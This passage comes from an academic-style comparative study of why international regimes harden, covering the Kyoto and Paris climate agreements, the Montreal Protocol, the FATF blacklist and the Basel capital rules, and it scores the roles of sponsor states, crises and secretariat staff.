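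The enforcement branch tried to agree by consensus. If that failed, it could decide by a three-quarters majority (eight votes if all ten members voted), which had to include a majority of the members from developed countries and a majority of those from developing countries. Under the old GATT, by contrast, the accused government could block every step.

The branch used this power in April 2008, when it found that Greece's system for measuring emissions did not meet the rules and suspended the country from emissions trading. Greece repaired the system and got its trading rights back that November. The branch later brought similar cases against Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine, among others.

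The penalty for missing a target was much weaker. A country that exceeded its allowance by 10 million tonnes would have had to give up 13 million tonnes from its next allowance. But Kyoto set no targets beyond 2012, and no government could receive a new one without its written consent. A government that expected a penalty could ask for a looser target to cancel it out, or refuse to take a target. The members also adopted the whole procedure by an ordinary decision, and they put off and never adopted the amendment that would have made its consequences legally binding.

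### Canada leaves and others stop

Canada avoided the penalty even more simply, by leaving the Protocol. Its emissions were well above the 1990 level, and in December 2011 its environment minister said that buying enough allowances would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Members could leave on a year's notice, so Canada gave notice that month and was out in December 2012, just before the five-year period ended. The Compliance Committee never ruled on Canada's target, and Canada paid nothing.

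The United States, Canada's closest trading partner, had no Kyoto target, which made compliance harder for Canada's government to defend at home. Japan and Russia stayed in the Protocol but refused targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. Japan complained that the treaty left out the largest emitters, the United States and China. The countries that took new targets produced only about 15% of world emissions, and the amendment containing those targets took effect on the last day of the period.

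Membership did grow in one case. Australia, which had stayed out with the United States, ratified in December 2007, after a change of government.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that stayed in Kyoto for the whole first period complied, nine of them only by buying allowances or credits. The fall of communism had cut eastern European emissions long before the treaty took effect, and the 2008 recession helped the other countries comply. Kyoto's good record is therefore little evidence of whether the Committee could have forced an unwilling government to cut emissions.

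### Softer targets and stricter reporting in Paris

Governments tried to agree on a successor in Copenhagen in 2009 and failed. Two years later in Durban they started again, this time aiming for an agreement that would apply to every country.

The United States and China then settled the dispute that had kept the Americans out of Kyoto. In November 2014 President Obama announced that the United States would cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and President Xi Jinping said that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The announcement had no legal force, but it addressed Bush's complaint that China was exempt and offered a model for the new agreement, with each government choosing its own target.

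The Paris Agreement of 2015 follows that form. Every member must submit a climate plan every five years, but has no legal duty to achieve the target in it. Obama could not expect the Senate to approve binding targets, so he needed an agreement he could join on his own authority. In the last hours in Paris, the American delegation objected to a sentence saying developed countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets, and the French hosts changed the word to "should".

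Reporting became stricter. Kyoto had required detailed annual accounts only from developed countries. Under the Paris rules, nearly all countries must report every two years in a common format, with some flexibility for poorer ones, and independent experts review the reports. Paris also has a compliance committee, but it must be non-punitive under the Agreement.

The table gives rough scores for each step. They describe the rules and not how many countries the rules cover.

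| Step | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, 1992 | Low on emissions | Low | Low |
| Kyoto text, 1997 | High for developed countries | High | Low, with the procedure postponed |
| American refusal, 2001 | The same on paper, but not yet in force | High | Low |
| Compliance rules and entry into force, 2001–05 | High, and now in force | High | Moderate |
| Canada's exit, 2012 | None for Canada | Unchanged | Unchanged, but never tested on a missed target |
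| US–China announcement, 2014 | None | Moderate | None |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Low on meeting targets, high on reporting | Low on what targets must contain, high on reporting | Low to moderate |
| American exits, 2020 and 2026 | Unchanged for other members | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The rules on emissions were hardest while the United States was outside them. Its return made them broader but weaker, because the American president could accept only terms that didn't need Senate approval. This doesn't fit the simple version of sponsorship theory well.

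### A secretariat in a straitjacket

The role of expert staff doesn't explain the climate rules well either. Busch (2009), in *The climate secretariat*, described the Convention's staff in Bonn as "making a living in a straitjacket". He found that they were a technocratic service without political influence of their own, and attributed this mostly to the subject. Limits on emissions affect energy, transport and farming at once, and governments leave officials little freedom on such a costly matter.

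Hickmann, Widerberg and colleagues, in *The Evolution of International Environmental Bureaucracies*, think the staff have since loosened the straitjacket. The secretariat grew from about a dozen people in 1991 to about 500 by 2017, when its yearly budget was around $90 million. After the Copenhagen talks failed, its staff began to work with cities, companies and campaign groups, hoping they would push governments towards a new agreement.

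One such project, Momentum for Change, gave awards to successful climate projects. The secretariat's mandate did not cover this, so its head, Christiana Figueres, and her team looked for money from private foundations. Governments then had no official ground to object, and some staff were surprised when governments welcomed the project. The secretariat also helped Peru launch an online register of climate pledges from cities, firms and investors, which held 12,549 commitments by 2017.

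Working through outsiders makes sense for a staff with no special access to information. Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024) point out in *Environmental Treaty Secretariats as Attention-Seeking Bureaucracies* that national delegations bring their own experts and have more papers than they can read. A secretariat that wants influence must therefore get negotiators' attention, either through the person chairing the talks or through outside pressure.

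The two views of the secretariat conflict less than they seem to, because Busch looked for influence on governments, while Hickmann and colleagues' strongest evidence is of influence on cities and companies. They rely partly on 17 interviews, many with the secretariat's own staff, and admit that the projects may have had no discernible effect on the climate. They don't trace any binding rule to a staff proposal. The closest they come is one official's view that the register helped to get cities and companies a formal place in the Paris Agreement. The secretariat's reach also grew while emission targets were becoming less binding, so a more active staff did not mean harder rules.

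### Ozone, with the United States in front

The ozone regime also began with a vague framework, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, and hardened with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. The Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

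The United States led this time. It had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a lawsuit by an environmental group was pushing the government towards further limits. In late 1986 it proposed a freeze, then cuts of up to 95%, together with trade restrictions and regular scientific reviews. Members of Congress were meanwhile preparing bills to restrict imports from countries that did not limit CFCs. The EC, whose chemical companies were large exporters, wanted little more than a cap. The final text contained the freeze, the trade restrictions and the reviews, with a cut about halfway between the two positions.

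The United States had a much stronger reason to sponsor the Montreal Protocol than Kyoto. Cass Sunstein compares official and academic estimates for the two treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, mainly from avoided skin cancer, even if no other country joined in. For Kyoto, he cites a cost of $325 billion and benefits of $12 billion. These figures depend heavily on how economists value lives and distant damage, and the Kyoto estimate probably understates the benefits, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The United States had go-it-alone power on ozone because it gained from acting alone.

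The trade measures gave other countries a reason to follow. Members could not import CFCs from countries outside the Protocol, and later could not import products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a small country 3, and its own cuts would bring it ozone protection worth 1. Other countries' cuts protect it whether or not it joins, so joining would leave it 2 worse off and it stays out. If staying out also means losing trade worth 4, it is 2 better off joining.

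Threats alone did not persuade China and India to join. They joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the change. The United States at first opposed the fund but gave way under pressure from its allies.

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed the UN Environment Programme, also mattered. He had no vote, but in April 1987 he called the heads of the main delegations to private meetings that produced an informal text, which became the basis of the Protocol's limits. He pressed for deep cuts while the EC was still resisting them. He had more room to act than the climate staff in Bonn because only a few companies made CFCs and substitutes looked feasible. The United States was pushing in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how far he would have got alone.

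### Did the ozone hole drive the 1987 text?

In May 1985, two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The Montreal Protocol followed 28 months later, and many accounts treat it as a response to this shock.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disputed this in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Nobody had yet proved what caused the hole, and some scientists suspected polar winds or the solar cycle. So the negotiators, according to Benedick, set the hole aside and based their arguments on computer models of slow, worldwide ozone loss.

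The timing mostly supports him. When governments adopted the Vienna Convention, before the British paper came out, they also adopted a resolution asking for talks on a protocol. The EC still opposed deep cuts in December 1986, a year and a half after the discovery. The 50% cut doesn't fit the shock either, since it would have been far too small for anyone who believed that CFCs were destroying half the ozone over a continent. Aircraft measurements linking the hole to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing.

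Karen Litfin takes the other side in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), arguing that the ozone hole changed the mood in which delegates read the models and made caution seem reasonable, even though they had agreed not to discuss the hole. This is plausible but hard to test, because an influence nobody mentioned leaves few traces in the record. The hole probably made resistance more embarrassing and perhaps the cuts somewhat deeper, but there would probably have been a protocol without it.

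The ozone hole had a clearer effect on what came next. Once scientists had confirmed the cause, DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000. The Protocol made it easy to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. This required only a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption, and the new limits also bound members who had voted against them.

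### What the American absence cost

Counting targets alone, Kyoto lost almost half of its promised emissions cut when the United States stayed out. The targets added up to about 5.2% of developed countries' 1990 emissions. The United States produced 36% of those emissions, so its 7% cut would have contributed about 2.5 percentage points, leaving 2.7 for everyone else. (This is approximate, since the 36% counts only carbon dioxide.) The actual loss was greater, because the United States would have been the largest buyer of emission allowances. Without it, Russia and Ukraine had far more allowances to sell than other countries needed, which lowered the price those countries had to pay if they missed their targets.

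The EU could reward Russia for joining, but it had no comparable way to punish the United States for staying out. Trade measures like those in the ozone treaty would have had to cover almost everything that takes energy to make, and their main target would have been the world's largest economy. A second-rank power can set up an international body but can't easily penalize a larger country for staying out.

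Kyoto's binding targets worked for one period, but Canada, Japan and Russia then gave them up, partly because the largest economies weren't bound. By contrast, countries have tightened the ozone limits several times since 1987, and every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol.

Paris has so far survived American departures better than Kyoto did. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined on 19 February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Friedman reports in *The United States officially leaves the Paris Climate Agreement* that no other country has left. One reason is probably that Paris requires so little. Canada avoided a large bill by leaving Kyoto, but a government that misses its Paris target owes nothing.

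In its latest withdrawal, unlike its first, the United States has also given notice that it will leave the Framework Convention, on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). A later president who wanted to return to the Paris Agreement would first have to rejoin the Convention, and lawyers disagree about whether that needs a new Senate vote. Even if the United States returns, other governments have little reason to expect it to stay.

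Members of an international body can keep its existing rules without the United States, but making new ones looks harder. The annual climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without an overall agreement. It was the first such failure since Copenhagen, according to the Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. The EU and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels. The United States sent no delegation, and China kept a low profile. James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean group, said no party had "sufficient gravitas" to bring the two sides together, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?* (2026).

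Fletcher may be right, but the failure had other causes too. A war in Iran and an oil price shock had shifted many governments' attention to energy security, and any determined group can block a decision that needs consensus. The Copenhagen talks had failed even with President Obama there. The damage was limited. Members still adopted decisions on several separate items, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), and their duties under the Paris Agreement did not change.

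## Do crises cause hardening or only hasten it?

The debt crisis of 1982 was probably necessary for the first Basel Accord, while the Montreal Protocol would probably have come without the ozone hole. Single cases like these can't show how much crises matter, because a shock and a willing sponsor often arrive together. A better test is a body that went through several shocks under much the same sponsor. If shocks cause hardening, its rules should harden after each shock and change little in between. If shocks only affect the timing, the reforms should already be under way when the shock comes.

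Two bodies come close to this. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering, and the Financial Stability Forum, which became the Financial Stability Board in 2009, coordinates financial regulators. The United States and its G7 partners led both for most of their history. After 2008 they shared the lead with the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil, so their sponsorship was only roughly constant.

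### A temporary group with a blacklist

G7 leaders created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 to keep drug money out of the banks. It had 16 members (15 governments and the European Commission), a limited term and no treaty. In 1990 it issued Forty Recommendations on how countries should detect, prevent and punish money laundering, and a year later it began checking whether members followed them, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019).

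FATF members soon wanted a way to press countries outside the group, but for most of the 1990s they could not agree on one. In 1998 they set up a working group, led by the United States, which drew up 25 criteria for judging countries. In 2000 the FATF published its first blacklist, naming 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories". Most were small offshore centres such as Nauru and the Cayman Islands, but the list also included Russia and Israel. A former delegate recalled it as "a shock for everyone concerned". The FATF published no clear method for assessing countries and gave them little chance to respond.

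The blacklist was the FATF's largest step in delegation, because a group of governments now publicly judged countries that had never joined it. No attack or bank failure set it off. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 had drawn some attention to offshore centres, but money laundering was not its main cause. So this hardening did not need a shock. American leadership and several years of preparation seem to have been enough.

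### How a listing hurts a country through its banks

The FATF cannot fine anyone, but a listing hurts because most banks need other banks to make payments abroad. A bank in a small country usually keeps an account with a large bank in New York, called its correspondent, and pays in dollars through that account. American regulators can punish the New York bank if it handles criminal money.

Suppose the New York bank earns $200,000 a year from the account and spends $50,000 checking the payments. After the FATF lists the small country, the bank has to check them more closely, which raises the cost to $250,000. The account now loses $50,000 a year, so the bank closes it, although no government told it to. If other correspondent banks do the same, importers in the small country struggle to pay suppliers and migrants struggle to send money home. Its government then has a strong reason to pass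 the laws the FATF wants.

The effects can be large. The head of one member's delegation recalled that listed countries had lost half their correspondent banking relationships within days. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF put a country on its "grey list", a milder category added later. The estimate covers more countries than the delegate's recollection, but countries on the list often have other problems that deter investors.

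This is a form of go-it-alone power. According to another delegate, Cuba at first dismissed the FATF as a tool of capitalist oppression, but it joined its FATF-style regional body after refusing to join became a ground for listing.

### Six parts of one body

Rodriguez Toribio (2022), in *Shades of (in)formality*, traced the FATF through three shocks, using its documents and 21 interviews, mostly with delegates and officials of other organisations. She scored six parts of the FATF separately: scope (what the rules cover and how members write them), monitoring (how members check compliance), enforcement (mainly the blacklist), the secretariat, the rules for admitting members, and the way members make decisions.

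| Part of the FATF | Before September 2001 | By 2007 | By 2013 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Very low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Monitoring | Low | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Enforcement | Very low | Very low | Medium | Medium |
| Secretariat | Very low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Decision-making | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low to medium |
| Membership | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

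The scores measure formality, not hardening. The first blacklist scores very low because members compiled it informally, yet it gave the FATF real power over other countries. The study is most useful for its dates and its account of who wanted what. Some of its claims about private bargaining rest on one or two interviews, which is hard to avoid when meetings leave no records.

### Terrorist financing after 11 September

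The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed what the FATF covered. Less than two months later, its members met in Washington and adopted eight Special Recommendations against terrorist financing. They had drafted these in private without recording who took part. Members also sent out a questionnaire on national laws, which 130 countries answered.

Much of the content of the FATF's Special Recommendations on terrorist financing already existed. The UN had adopted a treaty on the subject in 1999, but only four countries had ratified it when the 11 September attacks happened. In its first Special Recommendation, the FATF told countries to ratify the treaty. By the end of that September, the Security Council had also ordered all UN members to criminalise terrorist financing. The obligation therefore came from the UN, while the FATF made it more precise and could later check what countries did to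 meet it.

The attacks probably caused this extension of the FATF's work. Governments already had a treaty ready before the attacks but had little interest in it. They might eventually have given the subject to the FATF anyway, but there is no sign that they were about to.

The slower reforms fit better with the view that crises change only the timing of reform. Before the attacks, members had planned to revise the Forty Recommendations with advice from banks and other outsiders, and had discussed a common assessment method with the IMF and the World Bank. The attacks sped up work on the method, which members adopted in February 2004. But members also had to fit terrorist financing into everything they were doing, and the next round of country assessments began in January 2005, four years late.

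The September 11 attacks set back the FATF's blacklist. The FATF had named 23 jurisdictions by September 2001 and added none after the attacks, because its members cared more about getting terrorist financing laws adopted everywhere. The last country left the list in 2006. Rodriguez Toribio had expected criticism of the list to produce a fairer procedure in these years, but found that members let the list lapse instead.

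### A crisis that arrived after the draft

The 2008 financial crisis seems at first to have brought back the FATF's blacklist. In September 2009 G20 leaders asked the FATF to publish a list of high-risk countries by February 2010. By 2013 the FATF had reviewed 70 jurisdictions and publicly named 50.

But FATF members had decided on a new system in 2006, before the crisis began, and set up a permanent group to run it in 2007. American officials again led the work. Juan Zarate, a former US Treasury official, says one of their aims was to learn more about Iran's financial system. The new system addressed the main complaints about the first list by letting countries defend themselves and agree on a reform plan before the FATF listed them.

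Rodriguez Toribio concludes that the crisis did not directly cause the changes in enforcement or monitoring. The G20's request gave the list more authority and probably made it longer, but it can't have caused a decision that members had made three years earlier. Money laundering had not caused the crisis, but the FATF's reform benefited from the political attention that the crisis had drawn to finance in general.

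### Islamic State and the permanent mandate

The rise of Islamic State from 2014, and its attacks in Paris the next year, led to another special meeting and another questionnaire, this time covering 194 jurisdictions. Members changed some Recommendations, for example to cover people who travel abroad to fight, but saw no need for a new set. Most countries already had laws against terrorist financing but were convicting very few people under them. The problem was now weak enforcement at home, which another international rule could do little to fix.

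The main legal change came in March 2019, when the Security Council adopted Resolution 2462. It requires countries to criminalise terrorist financing even when the money has no link to a particular attack. The resolution combined the tough criminal laws that the United States and Russia wanted with the protection for humanitarian aid that European governments wanted. Rodriguez Toribio treats it as the moment when an FATF standard became binding law, and her "high" score for scope depends on it. That is somewhat generous, because the Council's 2001 order had already made much of the standard binding. The resolution was also hardly an emergency measure, because Islamic State had by then lost nearly all its territory.

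A month later, on 12 April 2019, ministers replaced the FATF's temporary mandate with an open-ended one and agreed a new funding model and more regular ministerial meetings. In its announcement, the FATF (2019) justified the open-ended mandate by the lasting nature of the threats and mentioned no recent event. The decision followed an internal review that had started in 2016. After 30 years of renewals, members were mostly recognising that the FATF had already become permanent in practice.

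### Why powerful members kept the rest loose

The same review considered turning the FATF into a treaty-based organisation. Less influential members were keener on the idea than most of the founders, who blocked it. Delegates' reasons against it included the cost and the risk of becoming too much like the UN. One delegate said that powerful countries would lose some of their extra power.

That power comes from the parts that stayed informal. All members formally make decisions in plenary meetings, but a small steering group settles most important matters beforehand, and the United States and Britain have always had seats on it. Admission is also negotiated informally. Russia was on the first blacklist when American officials began negotiating its entry, and the talks covered its removal from the list and a leading role in a new regional body. A delegate compared Saudi Arabia's later admission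 to haggling in a market.

Enforcement became more formal on paper, but powerful members still had several ways to keep control. The group that prepares the lists has few secretariat staff, and some of them come from member governments. Government officials chair it, and countries can bargain privately before the plenary meets. Governments also have some influence over monitoring, because they can ask for particular assessors and negotiate over their ratings. Weaker members proposed independent professional assessors, but stronger ones refused.

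A World Bank official told Rodriguez Toribio that European countries rarely ended up on either FATF list. The FATF has since put Malta, Croatia and Bulgaria on the grey list, so EU membership does not fully protect a country. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list.

The secretariat grew from three people in the early 1990s to about 50 by 2019. Its role changed mostly after 2001, when members had more work than their own officials could do. Members gave staff a leading role in assessing countries but limited their involvement in blacklisting.

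### The Asian crisis and a forum without powers

In July 1997 Thailand ran short of the foreign currency it needed to defend its exchange rate, and investors soon pulled money out of Indonesia, South Korea and other Asian countries. Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13% in 1998. Japan had proposed an Asian monetary fund to lend to countries in trouble, but the United States and the IMF opposed it and the proposal failed.

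The G7 set up the Financial Stability Forum in February 1999 instead. It brought together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, mainly from the G7, with the IMF, the World Bank and bodies such as the Basel Committee. The forum could study risks, promote existing standards and encourage its members to talk to one another. It had no treaty and a handful of staff in Basel, and its members did not have to submit to reviews. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea, which had suffered most in the crisis, had no seats.

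Western governments mostly blamed the crisis on weak banks and poor supervision in Asia. Their usual remedy was for Asian countries to adopt existing standards, often as a condition of IMF loans. This diagnosis was partly right, but it gave the G7 little reason to accept new limits on its own banks, which had lent much of the money. Although the shock was severe, the countries with the power to change the rules bore little of the loss.

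### What the banks did with Basel II

The Basel Committee began a large reform in September 1998, when it announced a review of its capital rules, partly because of the Asian crisis and partly because banks had learned to get around the 1988 Accord. One of its stated aims was to at least maintain the overall level of capital in the banking system. Lall (2011), in *From failure to failure*, asks why the result, Basel II, would have reduced that level.

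He argues that the largest international banks captured the process. Basel II let them use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, while smaller banks used a standard method. In a trial calculation, American regulators found that minimum capital would fall by an average of 15.5% at the banks using advanced models. A later international trial showed reductions of up to 26.7% at such banks and an increase of 1.7% at banks using the standard method. The rules also required very little capital against highly rated securities made from packaged loans, and these securities caused some of the biggest losses in 2008.

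Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of company loans. At the standard weight of 100%, it needs 8% of that, or $80 million, in capital. If its own model gives the loans an average weight of 60%, it needs only $48 million. The lower figure may be right, because the bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does, but the bank also saves money whenever its model sets the weight too low.

Lall attributes the capture to timing. Regulators don't need broad domestic approval for an agreement of this kind, so whoever joins the negotiations first has the most influence, and those who join later find the main choices already made. He argues that Basel II did not simply reflect American power, since Congress criticised American regulators for putting the country's own regional banks at a disadvantage.

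A shock can start a reform without determining whose interests the reform will serve. Basel II was much more precise than the 1988 Accord, so it was a step forward by measures of hardening, but it demanded less of the most important banks.

### A stronger board and Basel III

The 2008 crisis hit the G7 countries themselves. Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank with a large business in London, failed that September, and American and European governments rescued many other banks with public money. International bank rules were an obvious target for blame because several banks had met them until shortly before they needed help.

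In April 2009, less than seven months after Lehman's failure, G20 leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. All G20 countries became members and committed to follow international standards, undergo peer reviews and let the IMF and World Bank assess their financial systems every five years. The United States had its first such assessment in 2010. The Board became a separate legal entity in 2013, as an association under Swiss law, but its charter expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. Delegation rose somewhat from a very low level, but obligation hardly rose at all.

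The bank rules hardened more. Basel III, which the Basel Committee published in December 2010, raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank that dips into the buffer must limit its dividends and bonuses. Basel III also added rules on holding enough cash and a simple minimum ratio of capital to total assets, as Volcker had wanted in 1984. From 2012 the Committee published assessments of whether its members had put the rules into national law, and in 2014 it judged the EU "materially non-compliant".

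Some of this was ready in advance. American regulators already used a simple capital ratio, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements had argued for years that banks should build up capital in good times. The Forum had sent the G7 a long list of recommendations in April 2008. But nothing suggests that governments were about to more than triple the requirement for the highest-quality capital. The crisis probably caused that increase rather than just hastening it.

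Lall thinks Basel III failed for the same reasons as Basel II, because large banks again got involved early and won weaker rules than the Committee had wanted. He has a good case if Basel III is judged against the Committee's first ambitions, but the 2010 text still raised requirements substantially compared with the old rules. He also wrote before the Committee revisited the banks' models. In December 2017 it agreed that modelled risk-weighted assets must equal at least 72.5% of the standard figure. The bank in the example would then need $58 million instead of $48 million, so it would lose about a third of the saving from its model.

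### The bank failures of 2023

Members had promised to have national laws applying the 2017 rules in force by January 2023, but the United States missed that date. Two months later, Silicon Valley Bank in California failed. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. Two more American banks with over $100 billion each in assets failed within weeks, and the Swiss authorities arranged a rescue of Credit Suisse.

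A shock and a finished text were not enough to get the rules adopted quickly in the United States, which still had no final rule at the start of 2026. In July 2023, American regulators published a proposal that covered all banks with more than $100 billion in assets and would have raised the affected banks' capital requirements by about 16% in total. The banks ran a large public campaign against it, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a version that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by about 9%. Regulators did not adopt that version either. Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, took over bank supervision at the Federal Reserve in June 2025 and began preparing a replacement.

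The failures gave the proposal's supporters a weaker argument than 2008 had. Silicon Valley Bank failed largely because of poor management and weak supervision, and because American regulators had exempted banks of its size from parts of the Basel rules, which pointed to a domestic mistake. The remaining Basel rules dealt mostly with other risks, so adopting them would not have fixed the weaknesses that brought the bank down. Shareholders and the deposit insurance fund took most of the losses, and depositors got all their money back.

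The delay by one sponsor, the United States, also held back the agreed standard in the other main financial centres. Britain postponed its version of the rules to 2027, and the EU postponed the part on trading risks, because neither wanted its banks to face stricter rules than their American competitors.

### Which shocks harden rules

The shocks that did most to strengthen international bodies met three conditions, which match the first three steps of the crisis theory. The countries that bore the loss were able to change the rules, they blamed the loss on a gap in international rules, and someone had a usable proposal.

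| Shock | Who bore the loss | Did governments blame a gap in international rules? | Was a proposal ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian crisis, 1997–98 | Mainly Asian countries | Only partly | No agreed one | A weak forum, and more precise bank rules that asked for less capital |
| September 2001 attacks | The United States | Yes | Yes | New rules within two months |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | The United States and Europe | Yes | In part | Higher capital requirements and a somewhat stronger board |
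| Islamic State attacks, from 2014 | Many countries, including France | Less, since most rules existed | Little new was needed | Small changes, then a UN resolution |
| Bank failures, 2023 | Shareholders and deposit insurers | Mostly no | Yes, but for other risks | No final American rule by early 2026 |

Five shocks are too few to show which condition matters most, and knowing the result makes it easy to judge that a condition was met. Still, the events of 2023 suggest that a ready proposal achieves little when it doesn't fit the failure, and the Asian crisis suggests that the size of the damage matters less than where it falls. None of the conditions is necessary for hardening in general, since the FATF produced its first blacklist without a shock.

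How long the work takes after the shock may also matter. Members agreed on the eight Special Recommendations in under two months and on the Financial Stability Board in under seven, while political pressure was still high. The main text of Basel III took over two years, and the limits on banks' models took nine. Capital rules are technical and could not have been ready in two months, but each further year gave banks more time to lobby while public anger faded. The parts of Basel III still missing from American law in 2026 were the ones the Committee had finished last.

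## The cases compared

The FATF became stronger twice within two years, once without any shock and once less than two months after the September 11 attacks. Because the same body can become stronger for different reasons at different times, the comparison below treats each step separately. It covers twelve steps by eight bodies.

### How the marks work

A cause counts as strong if, without it, the step would probably not have happened within about ten years or would have been much weaker. It counts as weak if it mainly changed the date or details, and as absent if there is no sign that it did either.

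Each cause also has to fit its definition. A dominant power that agrees to a step, or stops opposing it, counts as a weak sponsor at most. Slow pressures such as a growing trade deficit don't count as shocks, and the national supervisors who met in Basel don't count as staff. A question mark follows each mark that a fair critic would change.

| Step | Sponsor | Shock | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSCE inspections, 1986 | Weak: Soviet Union dropped its opposition | Absent: no sudden event | Absent: no permanent staff |
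| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Strong: American proposals and trade threats | Weak (?): ozone hole, cause still unproven | Weak (?): Tolba's informal text |
| Basel Accord, 1988 | Strong: US–UK deal | Strong (?): debt crisis made Congress act | Weak: technical help for supervisors |
| First CSCE secretariat, 1990 | Weak: general agreement, no sign of pressure | Weak (?): end of the Cold War | Absent: no permanent staff yet |
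| IAEA reforms under existing authority, 1992–95 | Weak: American images and support | Strong: Iraq's secret programme | Strong: staff proposed and began them |
| WTO dispute system, 1995 | Strong: US–EC plan to leave the GATT | Absent: pressure built up over years | Weak (?): Dunkel's draft |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Strong: American diplomacy | Strong: Iraq's secret programme | Strong (?): first three full drafts |
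| FATF blacklist, 2000 | Strong: American-led working group | Absent: no attack or bank failure | Absent: very few staff |
| FATF terrorist financing rules, 2001 | Strong (?): Washington meeting, few records | Strong: September 11 attacks | Absent: members drafted in private |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997–2005 | Strong (?): EU, despite American refusal | Absent: no sudden event | Absent: technical service only |
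| Financial Stability Board, 2009 | Strong: G20 leaders | Strong: 2008 crisis | Absent: only a handful of staff |
| Paris reporting rules, 2015 | Strong (?): US–China announcement | Absent: no sudden event | Weak: work with cities and firms |

Nine of the 36 marks are doubtful, and three of those concern sponsors. Nobody recorded who drafted the FATF's rules on terrorist financing, so the American role is an inference. If only the United States counts as a "dominant power", Kyoto had no sponsor once Washington refused it. For Paris, the deal between the United States and China helps explain why both joined, but it is weaker evidence of who wanted strict reporting. American diplomats also softened the targets.

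The debt crisis might rate as only a weak influence on the Basel Accord, because three important governments still opposed a common standard four years after the crisis began. The ozone hole might rate as a strong influence if, as Litfin argues, it changed how delegates interpreted the science. The CSCE probably would not have gained a secretariat without the end of the Cold War, but that event gave members new tasks rather than exposing a failure of their rules.

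Dunkel's draft may have saved the Uruguay Round, and Tolba's text became the basis of the ozone limits, so both could count as examples of strong staff influence. The IAEA's drafts could count as an example of weak influence, since the United States might have written a treaty itself.

### Is any cause always present, or enough alone?

Sponsorship is marked strong in nine rows, shocks in five and staff in two. If a critic changed every doubtful mark against sponsorship and in favour of shocks, shocks would lead seven rows to six. That would take five changes in the same direction, so sponsorship is probably the more common cause, but its lead is not secure. Staff would reach only four rows even if every doubtful mark were changed in their favour.

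No cause is strong in every row. A sponsor is at least weakly present in all twelve, but a weak mark may mean only that a powerful member did not object. All five steps that needed a new treaty had a strong sponsor. The three steps without a strong sponsor needed no new treaty, as when the IAEA's staff used powers they already had and the CSCE's members made political commitments. This suggests that sponsorship matters most for obligation, because governments are slowest to accept new legal duties and someone has to reward or pressure the reluctant ones.

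The most common combination, a strong sponsor without a strong shock or strong staff, occurs five times. The second most common, a strong sponsor with a strong shock, occurs three times, always in finance. Bank rules may need a shock more than trade or ozone rules do because they impose costs on well-organised firms at home. The FATF's first blacklist, the only step in finance without a shock, fits this guess because its costs fell mostly on countries outside the group.

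The five successes in which a sponsor was the only strong cause don't show that sponsorship is sufficient, because sponsored efforts have also failed. The United States and the EU both wanted a permanent worldwide ban on customs duties on digital products and did not get it. President Obama attended the Copenhagen climate talks, which failed. No row has a strong shock or strong staff as its only strong cause, and each has clearly failed in some cases. The Asian crisis produced a forum without powers, and the IAEA staff's plan for checks on trade in nuclear equipment shrank to a voluntary scheme.

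### Do the causes follow a sequence?

The Additional Protocol is the only case in the table in which all three causes are strong. Iraq's nuclear programme exposed the gap in safeguards, the secretariat wrote the drafts, and American diplomats won over reluctant governments. This fits a sequence in which a crisis puts reform on the agenda, sponsors decide whether it happens, and staff shape its content. One case is not enough to show that the three causes generally combine this way.

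A shock started the discussion in five of the twelve steps. In most of the others, governments had a long-standing complaint, such as blocked panels in the GATT, secretive offshore banking or a climate treaty with vague aims. The call for an ozone protocol also came before the news of the ozone hole.

The claim about sponsors fits better, holding in nine rows. It also explains some delays, since Britain and the EU postponed parts of the Basel rules when the United States did not adopt them. The IAEA's reforms of 1992–95 and the two CSCE steps don't fit the claim, and Kyoto fits only because a second sponsor could replace the first.

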